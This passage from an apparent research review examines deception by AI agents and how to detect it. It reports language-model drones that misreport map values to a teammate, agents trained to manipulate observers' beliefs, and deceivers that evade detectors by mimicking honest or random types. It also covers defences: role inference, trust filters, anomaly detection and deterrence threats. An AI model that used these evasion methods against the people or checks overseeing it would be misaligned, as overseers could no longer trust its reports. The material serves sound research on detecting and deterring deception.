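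This result means a detector can ignore E's claims about whether the pass is open if A sees the pass before choosing a road. But A has to see the pass itself before every decision that depends on it, and seeing a barrier or an old photograph isn't enough. E may also have an incentive to deceive A about something else, for example by claiming that a snowplough will block the open pass in ten minutes.

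The definition covers some cases that few people would call deception. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can pass on or block an intelligence report that it hasn't read. Its goal is to prevent a human from launching a nuclear strike, and the human wants to strike only if the report predicts an attack. If an attack is unlikely, the human won't launch without the report, so the system blocks it. Under the definition, the system has an incentive to deceive the human about a report it hasn't read. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth because a guarantee that no such incentive exists would rule out many kinds of deception at once. However, a detector that uses the definition will give more warnings about agents that don't intend to deceive anyone.

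### An experiment with one informed agent

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a situation with nearly all the warning signs. Language-model agents played a coordinator and two drones exploring a grid. Each cell has a hidden value of −1, 0, 1 or 2, where −1 is a hazard. In each round, the coordinator chooses some target cells and sends them, with their true values, to Agent 1, the only drone that can see the whole map. Agent 1 passes the cells and their values on to Agent 2, which has no other source of information. Agent 2 picks a cell first, and Agent 1 then picks from the rest.

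Each drone aims first to maximise the team's score and then, as far as this allows, its own. Their interests therefore conflict only over which drone gets the better cell. Even so, 72 of the 128 values that Agent 1 reported (56%) were false. Across the eight trials, each with four rounds and 16 reported values, the share of false values ranged from 37.5% to 75%. The most common false reports changed a 2 to a 1 or a 1 to a 2.

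One trial that Huang and colleagues print in full shows how an agent could gain from deception. In the first round, Agent 1 reported a cell worth 2 as worth 0, and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. Agent 2 took the overvalued cell, and Agent 1 took the cell actually worth 2. The team scored 3, the most it could have scored with those targets. With true values, Agent 2 would presumably have taken the better cell, and the team would still have scored 3. The lie therefore moved a point from Agent 2 to Agent 1 without lowering the team's score, which the ranked goals allow. A designer who looked only at the team goal would have seen no conflict.

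Other false values in the same trial are harder to explain by self-interest. In the last round, Agent 1 reported a hazard as worth 1. The team would have lost points if Agent 2 had chosen it, and Agent 1 did not need this lie because it had already made another cell look better. Huang and colleagues count every mismatch as misreporting, so the 56% may include plain errors. They also describe Agent 1's distortions as restrained, but three of the nine false values in this trial were off by more than one point, including a cell worth 2 that it reported as a hazard.

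Misreporting was common in the eight trials, where one agent had both opportunity and a small motive. Because all the trials used the same set-up, they don't show how much each contributed. Finding out would take further trials, such as ones where Agent 1 had no score of its own or Agent 2 could look up one cell. Huang and colleagues did vary the information in a separate bargaining experiment, by telling a seller progressively more about a buyer's position. The seller's share of the surplus was largest when it knew the buyer's maximum price, but the share didn't rise steadily before that, and in one version a moderate advantage caused almost all negotiations to fail. Those results concern bargaining power, not false reports, but they are a reason not to assume that the danger grows in proportion to the private information.

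The map experiment also suggests a simple remedy, which is to let the coordinator message Agent 2 directly. The coordinator already had the true values but could send them only to Agent 1. If it could have sent Agent 2 the values of even a few cells, the chance of a check would have been above zero. When that chance is zero, any gain is enough to make a lie worthwhile.

### What the indicators miss

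An agent can use these methods only if it knows what the other agents want. The tests for payoff tables and influence models assume complete information about everyone's payoffs. In the snow-depth game, A doesn't know the depth but is assumed to know exactly how much E wants to exaggerate (b). If A thinks that b is 1/8, it reads a report of 0.5 as a depth of 0.09. But if b is really 1/16 and E reports accordingly, the true depth is 0.16. Relying on the equilibrium would then mislead A without any further effort by E.

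Firms competing for a road have reason to hide their payoffs, and an agent that has learned its behaviour may have no payoff table to inspect. An incomplete table is worse than a slightly inaccurate one. If E's owner secretly pays D to report closures and the table omits the payment, D appears to have no motive to deceive, and the indicators do not flag it.

Even with the right payoffs, an indicator shows only that an agent could deceive and would gain from it, not that it has done so. An honest vehicle in E's position would set off the same warning. If A responded by disbelieving every "closed" report from E, it would sometimes drive up to a pass that snow really had closed.

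The best reply to this objection is that the system can use an indicator to decide which reports to check. In the earlier example, E sends 200 of the 1,000 reports, including all 50 false ones. Suppose that 100 of E's reports are "closed", that all 50 false reports are among them, and that the other firms can check only 100 reports. They will find about five false reports if they choose at random, about 25 if they check only E's reports, and all 50 if they check E's "closed" reports. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* similarly suggests that a target could use the two kinds of region to decide how to allocate its defences.

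The firms can do better by looking for something unusual in the report itself as well as a motive to deceive. In *Detecting Deception in Intelligent Systems I*, Johnson and Santos adopted a model from psychology and cognitive science that separates detecting possible deception from analyzing it. Such a system can run a simple test on every report and check more closely only when the test finds something. In *Toward detecting deception in intelligent systems*, Santos and Johnson (2004) use surprise as the trigger. Their algorithms predict each agent's response and look for responses that differ from the prediction. The predictions come from collaborative filtering, which online shops use to guess a customer's tastes from those of similar customers. Other algorithms then classify the attempt at deception and correct it.

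A surprising report may be honest, so knowing which agents have a motive to lie helps the firms decide which alarms to check. The earlier detector raised 95 false alarms over the 1,000 reports, and 80 of them concerned A to D, which had no reason to lie. If the firms check only the alarms about E, they make 55 checks and find 40 lies.

Checks can also prevent lies. A hundred checks spread evenly over all the reports give each lie a 10% chance of exposure, well below the break-even point of 29%, so E still has reason to lie. Twenty-nine random checks among E's 100 "closed" reports are just enough to make lying unprofitable, provided that E knows about them. The remaining 71 can go to the other reports in case the firms have misjudged who has a motive. If the policy works, the firms will stop finding lies in E's reports. Firms that judge checks by the number of lies they catch will then be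 tempted to cut them, and once the rate falls below 29%, lying becomes profitable for E again.

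## Inferring a hidden role or goal in a known environment

A motive to lie doesn't by itself show that E is deceptive, because an honest vehicle could also gain by lying. To tell the two apart, an observer needs to see what E does and have some idea of what deceivers and honest agents would each do in E's place. It can then infer E's role by Bayes' rule. The same method works for a hidden goal, or any other private characteristic that affects how an agent acts.

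### Updating a belief about a role

The observer starts with a prior probability for each role. When the agent acts, the observer calculates the probability of that action under each role's policy (the likelihood), multiplies it by that role's prior, and rescales the results to sum to one. The resulting posterior probabilities serve as the priors for the next action.

Suppose exactly one of the five vehicles is a deceiver, and an outside observer knows this but not which one it is. Each vehicle then has a prior of 0.2. Suppose also that on a clear morning a deceiver reports "closed" with probability 0.6, while an honest vehicle does so with probability 0.2 because cameras sometimes fail. If E reports "closed", the probability that E is the deceiver becomes

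(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43.

The other four vehicles fall from 0.20 to about 0.14 each, because only one of the five can be the deceiver.

Later updates are easier to follow as odds. The prior odds that E is the deceiver are 1 to 4. A report of "closed" triples them, since 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a report of "open" halves them, since 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. After three reports of "closed" on three clear mornings, the odds are 27 to 4, or 87%. This treats the three reports as separate evidence, but if ice can stay on a camera all week, the observer is counting one fault three times.

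Now suppose E copies the honest policy and reports "closed" on only 20% of clear mornings. The same report now gives

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2,

which is just the prior. More reports won't help, because no amount of evidence separates two roles that behave identically. E doesn't even have to stop lying. It can still send the others into the valley on one clear morning in five, and its lies will look like camera faults.

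This result assumes that the observer knows about the change. If it still expects deceivers to report "closed" 60% of the time, it will count every "open" from E as evidence of honesty. After ten clear mornings with two reports of "closed" and eight of "open", the odds that E is a deceiver fall to 1/4 × 3² × (1/2)⁸, or less than 1%, and the observer wrongly clears E.

### Deducing roles in board games

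Hidden-role games suit this method because the rules supply the prior and each side's goal. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) applies it in DeepRole, a program that plays Avalon. In the paper's five-player version, two players are spies (the "Evil" side) and three belong to the resistance. One resistance player, Merlin, knows every role, and one spy, the Assassin, can turn a loss into a win for the spies by identifying Merlin. There are 10 possible pairs of spies, two choices of Assassin within each pair and three choices of Merlin, so DeepRole tracks 60 possible role assignments.

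For an assignment ρ and a public record of the game h, its belief is

b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) × [1 if h allows ρ, otherwise 0] × ∏ᵢ πᵢ(h, ρ).

Here b(ρ) is the prior, 1/60 for each assignment, and πᵢ(h, ρ) is the probability that player i would have acted as it did if ρ were true. DeepRole calculates the players' policies by counterfactual regret minimisation, which resembles self-play and repeatedly raises the probability of actions that would have led to better results.

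The middle term is needed because DeepRole calculates each player's likelihood separately. Suppose two players go on a mission and it fails. Resistance players must always support a mission, so at least one of the two is a spy. Without the middle term, the formula would still give a positive probability to assignments where both belong to the resistance, because it would treat each player as having supported the mission. The middle term sets these probabilities to zero, which removes 18 of the 60 assignments. Before any policies are taken into account, the chance of being a spy rises from 40% to 57% for the two players on the mission and falls to 29% for the other three.

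DeepRole also played 2,189 games in mixed groups with people on a website for Avalon players. It had never trained on human games and ignored the chat. Playing with four humans, DeepRole won 60% of its games, while a human in the same position won 48%. Those figures include games as a spy, when DeepRole already knew who was on its side. As a resistance player with four humans, it won 51% of 37 games, with a standard error of eight points. Humans won 40% in that role, so the difference could be due to chance.

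The evidence is firmer for groups with four copies of DeepRole. Over thousands of games, a fifth copy on the resistance side won 34% of the time, while a human in the same position won 26%. However, the other players in those groups used the strategy that DeepRole assumed they would use. Its beliefs about human players were less reliable. When three missions succeeded, it quickly identified the two spies, but when three failed, it was often because DeepRole had not identified them.

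Later systems obtain their probabilities in other ways. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) fixes the number of Evil players and searches for the most likely assignment of roles. *CSP4SDG* (2025) uses each new piece of hard evidence to rule out assignments, then scores the rest. *CoupVisor* (2026), which advises players of the card game Coup, multiplies its belief in a role by a ratio that depends on what the player has claimed. The ratio is 4.5 when a player claims a role that can block a theft, lower than for other claims because two different roles can block one. The program also reduces its belief in a role as cards of that role are revealed. With one of three copies still hidden, it multiplies the belief by (1/3)^0.7, or about 0.46.

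A fixed ratio avoids the need to calculate a policy, but it relies on an assumption about how often players bluff. In a group that bluffs constantly, a claim is weak evidence, and a ratio of 4.5 would make the program give it too much weight.

### Turning the inference against the observer

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser trained agents to manipulate this kind of inference. In their game, Rescue the General, soldiers can see only a few tiles around them. In the main scenario, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one green soldier harvests trees. The soldiers can move and shoot but can't talk. Blue soldiers can use a soldier's identifying colour to track its past behaviour, but they can't see its team. The red soldier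 can see the team of any soldier in view.

During training, a neural network estimates the probabilities of every other player's role for each agent. It learns to do this from the players' true roles, without explicitly applying Bayes' rule. A second set of outputs, called inverse predictions, estimates what the other players believe about the agent.

Red uses the inverse predictions in a method called Bayesian belief manipulation. For an action a, it estimates the factor by which an observer would change its belief in red's true role:

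factor = π_true(a | h) / Σ_z π_z(a | h) P(z).

The numerator is the probability of the action under red's true role. The denominator is the action's average probability over all roles z, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each role is. Red receives a bonus of −log(factor), so it gains from actions that make its true role seem less likely. In the road example, a report of "closed" has a factor of 0.6/0.28 ≈ 2.1 and gives the deceiver a bonus of −0.76. A report of "open" has a factor of 0.4/0.72 ≈ 0.56 and gives it a bonus of 0.59.

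The h in the formula is red's estimate of what the observer thinks red has seen. This matters if red shoots towards the general, because a blue player who believes red can see the general will take the shot as strong evidence of red's role. If the blue player doesn't know the general is there, red may be able to shoot without revealing much about its role.

Aitchison and colleagues state three assumptions. First, agents that aren't deceiving update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Second, everyone knows the policy of each role, though not which player has which role. Third, agents reason only to the second order of theory of mind, so red considers what blue believes about red, but blue doesn't consider that red may be shaping this belief. Aitchison and colleagues partly relax the second assumption by having agents predict one another's action probabilities directly, but training still requires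 every player's current policy.

If the first two assumptions hold, so that the observer has the right policies and the right prior, the deceiver's average bonus, −log(factor), over its own actions can't be above zero. The deceiver that reports "closed" 60% of the time averages −0.22, and one that copies the honest policy averages exactly zero. To average above zero, a deceiver has to act in ways that the observer doesn't expect from its role, which means the observer's model is wrong. For example, if the observer still expects 60% and the deceiver has switched to 20%, the average is about +0.32.

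In the experiment, blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 when they trained against red players with the bonus, and 0.707 against red players without it. Aitchison and colleagues give 0.659 as the score for a blue player that relied only on team sizes, and conclude that the deceivers left blue worse off than if it had seen nothing. This could happen only if blue's model of the other players' policies was wrong, because observation can't on average worsen the estimates of a Bayesian with a correct model. The evidence that blue was worse off is fairly weak. The 95% interval for the first result is 0.617 ± 0.08, which includes 0.659 and overlaps the interval around 0.707, and each condition had only four training runs.

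The effect on the game was small. Red scores 10 points for a win and −10 for a loss. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, and only at the end of training. If every game had ended in a win or a loss, red would have won about 14% of games instead of 6%. The role predictions were used to help set red's bonus but not to choose blue's moves, which may be one reason red gained so little by making them wrong.

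Without the bonus, red didn't learn to deceive, but green did. Green at first acted in ways that revealed its role, then increasingly hid it, although it earned nothing for doing so. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red's imitation of green made blue hostile to green soldiers, so green had to hide its role to survive. If so, a deceiver can also change the behaviour of players who have no reason to mislead a detector about the general.

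### Rejecting messages that don't fit a teammate's actions

Members of a team that trained together have an advantage over players in a hidden-role game, because each knows how a cooperative partner should act. In Piazza and Behzadan's method, agents use this knowledge to decide which messages to accept. The method is tested on a team of agents that tries to cover a grid, where each agent combines its own observations with those its neighbours send. A self-interested agent on the same channel can learn to send false messages that leave more of the grid for it to cover.

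The filter compares what a sender reports with what it does next. An agent uses the team's value function, an estimate of how good each action is, to find the sender's best action if the report were true. It then measures how much worse the sender's actual action was. If the difference is within a set threshold, the action counts as consistent with the message. E would fail this check if it reported the pass "closed" and then drove over it.

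Trust starts at 1 and changes after every step. If the sender did what the observer's own policy would have done, trust rises by

s × (number of consistent actions so far) / (number of steps).

Otherwise, trust falls by s times the share of inconsistent actions. The experiments used s = 3.7. At the tenth step, an agent with three inconsistent actions would lose 3.7 × 3/10 = 1.11. If it then acted as expected, it would gain 3.7 × 8/11 ≈ 2.69. Assuming that trust stays between 0 and 1, an agent could go from full trust to none and back within two steps.

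Piazza and Behzadan trained five cooperative agents for 6 million time steps, then trained a self-interested agent against them for another 6 million. The cooperative agents then adapted to this opponent for 6 million more steps while its policy stayed fixed. Piazza and Behzadan tested the defence with three cooperative agents and one self-interested agent. They compared it with a filter that learned what normal messages look like and rejected any that differed too much.

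Before the third phase, the team covered a similar share of the grid with either defence. The cooperative agents then changed how they communicated, and the message filter began to reject honest messages because they no longer resembled its training data. The defence based on actions kept working, though it distrusted honest agents more often than it trusted the adversary, which Piazza and Behzadan attribute to its design. They publish these results as graphs without exact figures, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are. They also found that the team did about as well when the self-interested agent sent correct messages as when it sent none, so the damage came mostly from its false messages rather than its presence.

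The filter can catch a liar only if the lie and the truth call for different actions. If E had a delivery in the valley anyway, it could report "closed", take the valley road and appear consistent. Piazza and Behzadan also assume that a third party can verify where each agent is, because an agent could otherwise lie about its position to make a bad move look sensible.

The agents don't need direct access to one another's policies if they can learn to predict one another. In Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent has a neural network that predicts a teammate's next action from the agent's own observations. Its score for the teammate is the average of

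log(probability of the action taken / probability of the most likely action).

If a teammate has three options with predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, choosing the first scores 0 and choosing the last scores about −1.95. A low average score suggests that someone has taken control of the teammate or is feeding it false observations. When all the actions are equally likely, every choice scores 0, so the scores provide no evidence either way.

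Kazari and colleagues tested the method on two published attacks, in two StarCraft battles, a predator-prey chase and a food-collecting game. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector rates a random attacked game as more suspicious than a random normal one. The detector scored between 0.873 and 1, where guessing would score 0.5. They then trained an attacker that had access to the predictions and the detection thresholds. In most of the games, it could avoid detection only by acting much like a normal teammate, which meant doing less harm. In the food-collecting game, however, one attack did as much harm as an unrestricted one, and the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. Copying the honest policy therefore does not always limit the harm an attacker can do. Kazari and colleagues suggest that where a task demands very precise cooperation,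 a small departure from that policy may be enough to ruin it. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) extends the approach to continuous actions, where agents choose from a range of values instead of a short list.

### When the detector's model is wrong

All these detectors receive information that agents outside a laboratory may not have.

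| Setting | What the detector has in advance | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon (DeepRole) | Rules, payoffs, number of players in each role, and policies calculated from these | Players who follow other strategies |
| Rescue the General | Every role's policy and the players' true roles during training | A role or policy absent from training |
| Grid coverage | The team's policy and value function, and verified locations | An honest agent with other preferences |
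| StarCraft and similar team games | Many games played by the team with fixed policies | Teammates that keep learning |

Wrong rules are most harmful when a detector treats them as certain. If a detector applied the Avalon rule about failed missions to warehouse robots, one accident would make it permanently rule out the true explanation. It can avoid this by giving failures by honest robots a small probability instead of zero. Suppose two of five robots are saboteurs, and a two-robot job fails 5% of the time if both robots are honest and 50% otherwise. After one failure, the chance that both robots are honest drops from 30% to about 4%, and later successes can raise it again.

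Errors about another agent's payoffs are harder to notice because they make honest behavior look like misconduct. Suppose C's owner pays a toll on the pass and A's doesn't. C sees that the pass is open, truthfully reports "open", and takes the valley road to avoid the toll. By A's preferences, this is a bad choice for a vehicle that believes the pass is open, so the filter of Piazza and Behzadan would treat it as evidence against C. A would stop listening to an honest vehicle because the two have different costs. Agents that share a policy don't have this problem, but five competing firms have no reason to share one.

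A list of roles can also be too short. Suppose the observer considers only the two roles from the worked example, and ice on B's camera makes B report "closed" on half of all clear mornings. Neither role fits this behavior, but Bayes' rule only compares the roles on the list. After 20 mornings with ten reports of "closed", the odds that B is a deceiver are 1/4 × 3¹⁰ × (1/2)¹⁰, which makes the observer 94% sure.

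Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, propose testing the assumed types during the interaction by comparing an agent's actions with what its supposed type would do. Such a test could eventually clear B of suspicion, but it needs many observations. A deceiver would be expected to report "closed" on 12 of the 20 mornings, so B's ten reports are not unusual for a deceiver. After 200 mornings at the same rate, B would have reported "closed" 100 times against an expected 120, a gap of nearly three standard deviations.

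Albrecht and colleagues prove that the observer's predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the true type is on the list, every listed type has a positive prior, and each agent keeps the same type throughout. The observer may still fail to identify the type. In one of their examples, an agent cooperates until the observer defects, then switches to permanent defection with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. An observer that always cooperates will predict every move correctly but learn nothing about which type it faces. A deceiver that lies only when the stakes are high poses the same problem, because until then the observer can forecast its behaviour accurately without learning anything about its role.

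The posterior can become undefined if an agent changes type. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of an agent that switches at random between a type that always plays A and one that always plays B. Once it has played both, each type has a probability of zero. Adding the likelihoods over time instead of multiplying them avoids this problem but causes errors in other cases. If an agent always plays A, and the alternative is a type that plays A half the time, adding gives the true type a probability of 2/3 and the other 1/3, however long the observer watches. For an agent like E, which mixes lies with honest reports, it is safer to define a single type that lies with some probability than to treat E as switching between an honest type and a lying one.

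Learning causes a similar problem, since an agent's policy can change after the detector has modelled it. Kazari and colleagues train their predictors only after the team has finished learning, so they can treat the policies as fixed. If the team trained further, honest teammates could look compromised until the predictors were retrained on new data. Piazza and Behzadan's defence still worked in the third phase of training because the cooperative agents share a policy, which gives each of them an up-to-date model of the others. Their self-interested opponent had stopped learning by then, so the experiment doesn't show how well the defence would work against an opponent that kept learning.

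*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tests a detector for faulty or hostile traffic lights that does not need a separate model of each kind of misbehaviour. The detector looks for lights whose actions, or whose use of a learned communication network, differ from those of the rest. In a simulated grid of 25 junctions with about 10% of the lights compromised, the full detector reached an AUC of 0.843 when the attack inverted the lights' observations. When compromised lights coordinated their signals, a version of the detector that used only the lights' actions reached 0.917. Murimi concludes that the usefulness of each kind of evidence depends on the attack, so an operator would still have to guess which kind of attack to expect. The experiments also gave the detector the true share of compromised lights, which set how many it flagged. If that share were set at 20% when the true figure was 10%, at least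 half of the flagged lights would not be compromised.

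## When the deceiver reasons further than the detector

The red soldier in Rescue the General reasoned one step further than the blue soldiers, because it considered what they would infer from its actions. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, study what the shallower agent can do when it can't reason any further. They propose that it watch for behaviour that fits none of its models, and threaten to stop cooperating if it finds any.

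### Levels of reasoning

An agent's depth of mentalising, or level, is the number of steps it can take in reasoning about other agents' reasoning. An agent at level −1 has no model of anyone else and treats other agents' actions as part of the environment. A level-0 agent models others as level −1, a level-1 agent models others as level 0, and so on.

A level −1 vehicle reports whatever its camera shows. At level 0, A assumes that E is a level −1 vehicle and uses E's record to estimate how often E's camera fails. At level 1, E knows that A reasons this way and can work out how each report will change A's estimate. At level 2, A would work out which report E would send to mislead a level-0 listener, and would interpret E's reports accordingly.

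A level-0 agent can't represent a level-1 opponent. All of A's models of E describe a vehicle that ignores A. An accurate model of the level-1 E would have to contain a model of A, which would have to contain A's model of E, and so on without end. *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (2024), an early version of the same work, explains that the agent would have to model itself from outside the hierarchy. A could move up to level 2, but E could then move up to level 3.

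This restriction applies to models with a finite number of levels. A Nash equilibrium has no top level because it assumes common knowledge of how everyone behaves, which Alon and colleagues consider unrealistic for many social interactions. Even in a finite hierarchy, A can tally E's actions and predict that E will keep behaving the same way. But A can't explain E's behaviour, so it can't predict how E will respond if A changes its own.

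### A model that contains another agent

Alon and colleagues build on the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or IPOMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. The ordinary version describes a single agent that can't see the full state of its environment. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, revises them after each observation, and chooses actions based on the total reward it expects over time. The interactive version makes another agent part of the state, so the first agent is also uncertain about what the other wants and believes. Some of those beliefs may be about the first agent.

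In notation, a level-k agent has beliefs about an interactive state

is_k = ⟨s, θ_{k−1}⟩, with θ_{k−1} = ⟨ψ, b_{k−1}⟩.

Here s is the state of the environment and θ is the other agent's type. The type consists of that agent's persona ψ, which covers its payoffs and sensors, and its belief b_{k−1}. That belief is about an interactive state containing a type of level k − 2, and so on down to an agent with no model of others. Alon and colleagues leave out uncertainty about s, so a level-0 agent only has to infer its opponent's persona, using Bayes' rule.

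A level-1 agent can use the same framework to plan a deception. The effect of its present policy π on its later reward V runs through the target's belief b_T and the target's policy π_T:

∂V/∂π = (∂V/∂π_T) × (∂π_T/∂b_T) × (∂b_T/∂π).

The deceiver's actions change the target's belief, the belief changes the target's policy, and the new policy changes the deceiver's later reward. The deceiver weighs this delayed effect against the immediate reward it gives up by taking those actions. A level-0 agent can't plan this way because it models its opponents as having no beliefs to change.

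### Pretending to be random

The main experiment is a simulated ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives 1 and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. If it refuses, both get nothing.

A level-0 receiver considers three types of level −1 sender. One makes random offers. The other two want to keep as much as possible and have a threshold ψ of 0.1 or 0.5, so an accepted offer a is worth 1 − a − ψ to them. A threshold sender opens with an offer near zero and raises it after each refusal, so the receiver refuses until the offers stop improving. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, because its next offer doesn't depend on the last one, so the receiver's best policy against it is to accept any offer.

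A level-1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, such as 0.5. Under the article's formulas, a threshold sender opens with 0.5 about 1% of the time, and a random sender does so 9% of the time. If the receiver starts by considering the three types equally likely, this offer raises its probability that the sender is random from 33% to about 80%. The level-1 sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver still can't rule out a random sender, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, including a very low one.

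In the simulations, the receiver favoured the random type in all 12 rounds. A sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and a sender with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more. Removing the random type from the receiver's list would not solve the problem, because a deceiver can imitate any type that the receiver treats better than the deceiver's own.

Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive only if it meets four conditions. It must give the deceiver at least as high a reward as any other policy, make the victim consider a wrong type at least as likely as the true one, and lead the victim to a worse decision. The deceiver must also reason more deeply than the victim. This last condition is too restrictive for a general definition, since an agent can lie about something only it has seen to another agent that reasons just as deeply.

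### Two tests for an unfamiliar opponent

Alon and colleagues compare their defence to guarding an ant colony against a parasite that looks like an ant. Its appearance may fool the guards, but they can still notice that it eats instead of working. The Aleph-IPOMDP, named after the label ℵ for opponents the receiver can't model, gives the receiver two such tests. For each type of opponent it can model, the receiver simulates how that type would act and how much the receiver itself would earn, then compares both with what has happened.

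The first test asks whether the opponent's actions are typical of the type. If the type's actions don't depend on the history of the game, the test compares frequencies. Each action must satisfy

|observed frequency − expected frequency| ≤ δ × expected frequency.

A fixed δ works badly in short games. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 0.091. With δ = 0.3, the observed frequency of every offer would have to lie between 0.064 and 0.118. In a 12-round game, every offer would have to occur exactly once, but that fills only 11 rounds, so a random sender would always fail. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ change with the number of rounds.

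For types that react to earlier rounds, the receiver uses file compression instead. It simulates 200 sequences of actions for each type and compresses them with gzip, which shrinks repetitive sequences more than varied ones. The opponent passes if the compression ratio of its real sequence lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios. A sender that keeps offering 0.1 will probably fail the test for the random type because its offers are too repetitive. A larger δ makes this test stricter but makes the frequency test more lenient.

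In the second test, the opponent passes if the receiver's total earnings lie between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals. If the receiver accepts every offer from a random sender, it earns 6 on average over 12 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. With ω = 0.1, the total must lie between about 4.6 and 7.4. A sender that always offers 0.1 would give the receiver only 1.2, and so fails. The opponent also fails if the receiver earns far more than expected, although a designer can disable this upper limit.

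The reward test would be useful on the road because the victim doesn't have to identify any lies. Suppose the pass is open on 80% of days, using it saves A an hour each time, and A relies on E's reports. Over 50 days, A expects to save 40 hours, give or take about three. If E lies on a quarter of the open days, A saves only about 30. A shortfall that large is very unlikely to be chance, but an unusually snowy winter would produce the same one.

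After each round, the receiver removes any type that has failed either test. It never restores one, because the model assumes that agents don't change type. Once no types are left, the receiver concludes that it is facing an opponent it can't model.

### Why a threat can deter a deeper reasoner

The receiver then stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and follows a fixed defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every remaining offer, which is known as a grim trigger. This also hurts the receiver, since it loses whatever the sender would still have offered. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the receiver uses minimax, choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

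The threat works because the deceiver reasons more deeply than the receiver. A level-1 sender can simulate the receiver, including the tests, so it knows which offers would end the game. Alon and colleagues deliberately allow it this knowledge, without which it would have no reason to hold back. The deceiver can still pretend to be random, but it has to vary its offers and pay the receiver roughly what a random sender would.

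How much a sender gains by imitating random offers depends on its threshold. Random offers average 0.5. A sender with a threshold of 0.1 that matched this average would still gain 0.4 a round by its own valuation, while a sender with a threshold of 0.5 would gain nothing. Consistent with this, the high-threshold sender in the simulations imitated random offers only when both tests were lenient.

On the road, A's equivalent of a grim trigger would be to ignore E's reports for good. E would then gain nothing from lying to A, and A would lose only E's honest reports. The threat would be weaker if E could rejoin the channel under another name.

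### What the defence gained in the ultimatum game

With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. Alon and colleagues then tried five values of each setting and measured the receiver's average earnings per round.

| Sender | Receiver's earnings without the defence | Receiver's earnings with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Truly random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at lenient settings, less at strict ones |
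| Deceiver, threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 at most settings, about 0.2 at best |
| Deceiver, threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | Below 0.1 unless both δ and ω are 0.1 |

The defence usually makes the outcome more equal, but it doesn't always leave the receiver better off. Against the high-threshold deceiver, it mostly lowers both players' earnings. Against the low-threshold deceiver, the receiver gains about 0.1 a round at best, which is roughly what it loses against a truly random sender at lenient settings. A receiver that met low-threshold deceivers and random senders equally often would therefore gain almost nothing on average. The defence would be worthwhile if low-threshold deceivers were more common than random senders, or if the threat drove deceivers away and left the receiver free to find better partners, though the simulations don't include other partners.

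The article describes ω inconsistently, so the best setting is hard to determine. According to one passage, a small ω narrows the range of acceptable rewards, but in the published algorithm a large ω does so, and the false-alarm results match the algorithm. The article also gives the number of simulated games per setting as 50 in one place and 20 in another.

The preprint, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), is more optimistic about the defence. It describes the same games and reports the same advantage of 40% to 70% for the undefended case, but it also reports that the receiver earned almost 0.5 a round against deceivers at some settings. It attributes the end of one illustrated game to repeated offers, while the article attributes it to low rewards. The article does not explain these changes,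 but its figures are probably the better guide because they are more recent and have passed peer review.

The preprint also calls the outcome more equitable "if potentially less lucrative". The journal version drops this qualification, although its results support it.

### Bluff and counter-bluff in a zero-sum game

In the second game, one of two payoff tables, chosen at random, applies for 12 rounds. One player chooses a row and the other a column. Each entry is the amount the row player earns and the column player loses.

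| Payoff table and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second table, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second table, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The column player doesn't know which table applies, and neither player sees any rewards until the end. A level −1 row player that knows the table assumes all columns are equally likely. In the first table, it expects a reward of 2 from Top and 2/3 from Bottom, so it plays Top. In the second, Bottom has the higher expected reward, so it plays Bottom. A level-0 column player can therefore infer the table from the row and choose the column where the reward is 0.

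A level-1 row player exploits this inference. If the first table applies, it plays Bottom first. The column player concludes that the second table applies and chooses Left, which gives the row player a reward of 4. On average, the row player's reward was 7 points higher than the column player's, and the largest possible gap was 8.

A level-2 column player expects this bluff. When it sees Bottom, it infers that the first table applies and chooses Right, which earns it 2 a round at the row player's expense. The level-1 row player can't represent such an opponent, so it attributes the column player's choices to noise.

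Alon and colleagues then gave the row player the Aleph mechanism. Only its typicality test could help, because the rewards were hidden. The test flagged the column player, and the row player switched to minimax. In the first table, Top never gives less than 0 but Bottom can give −2, so the row player chose Top, as an honest player would have done. The column player responded with Middle, and both earned 0.

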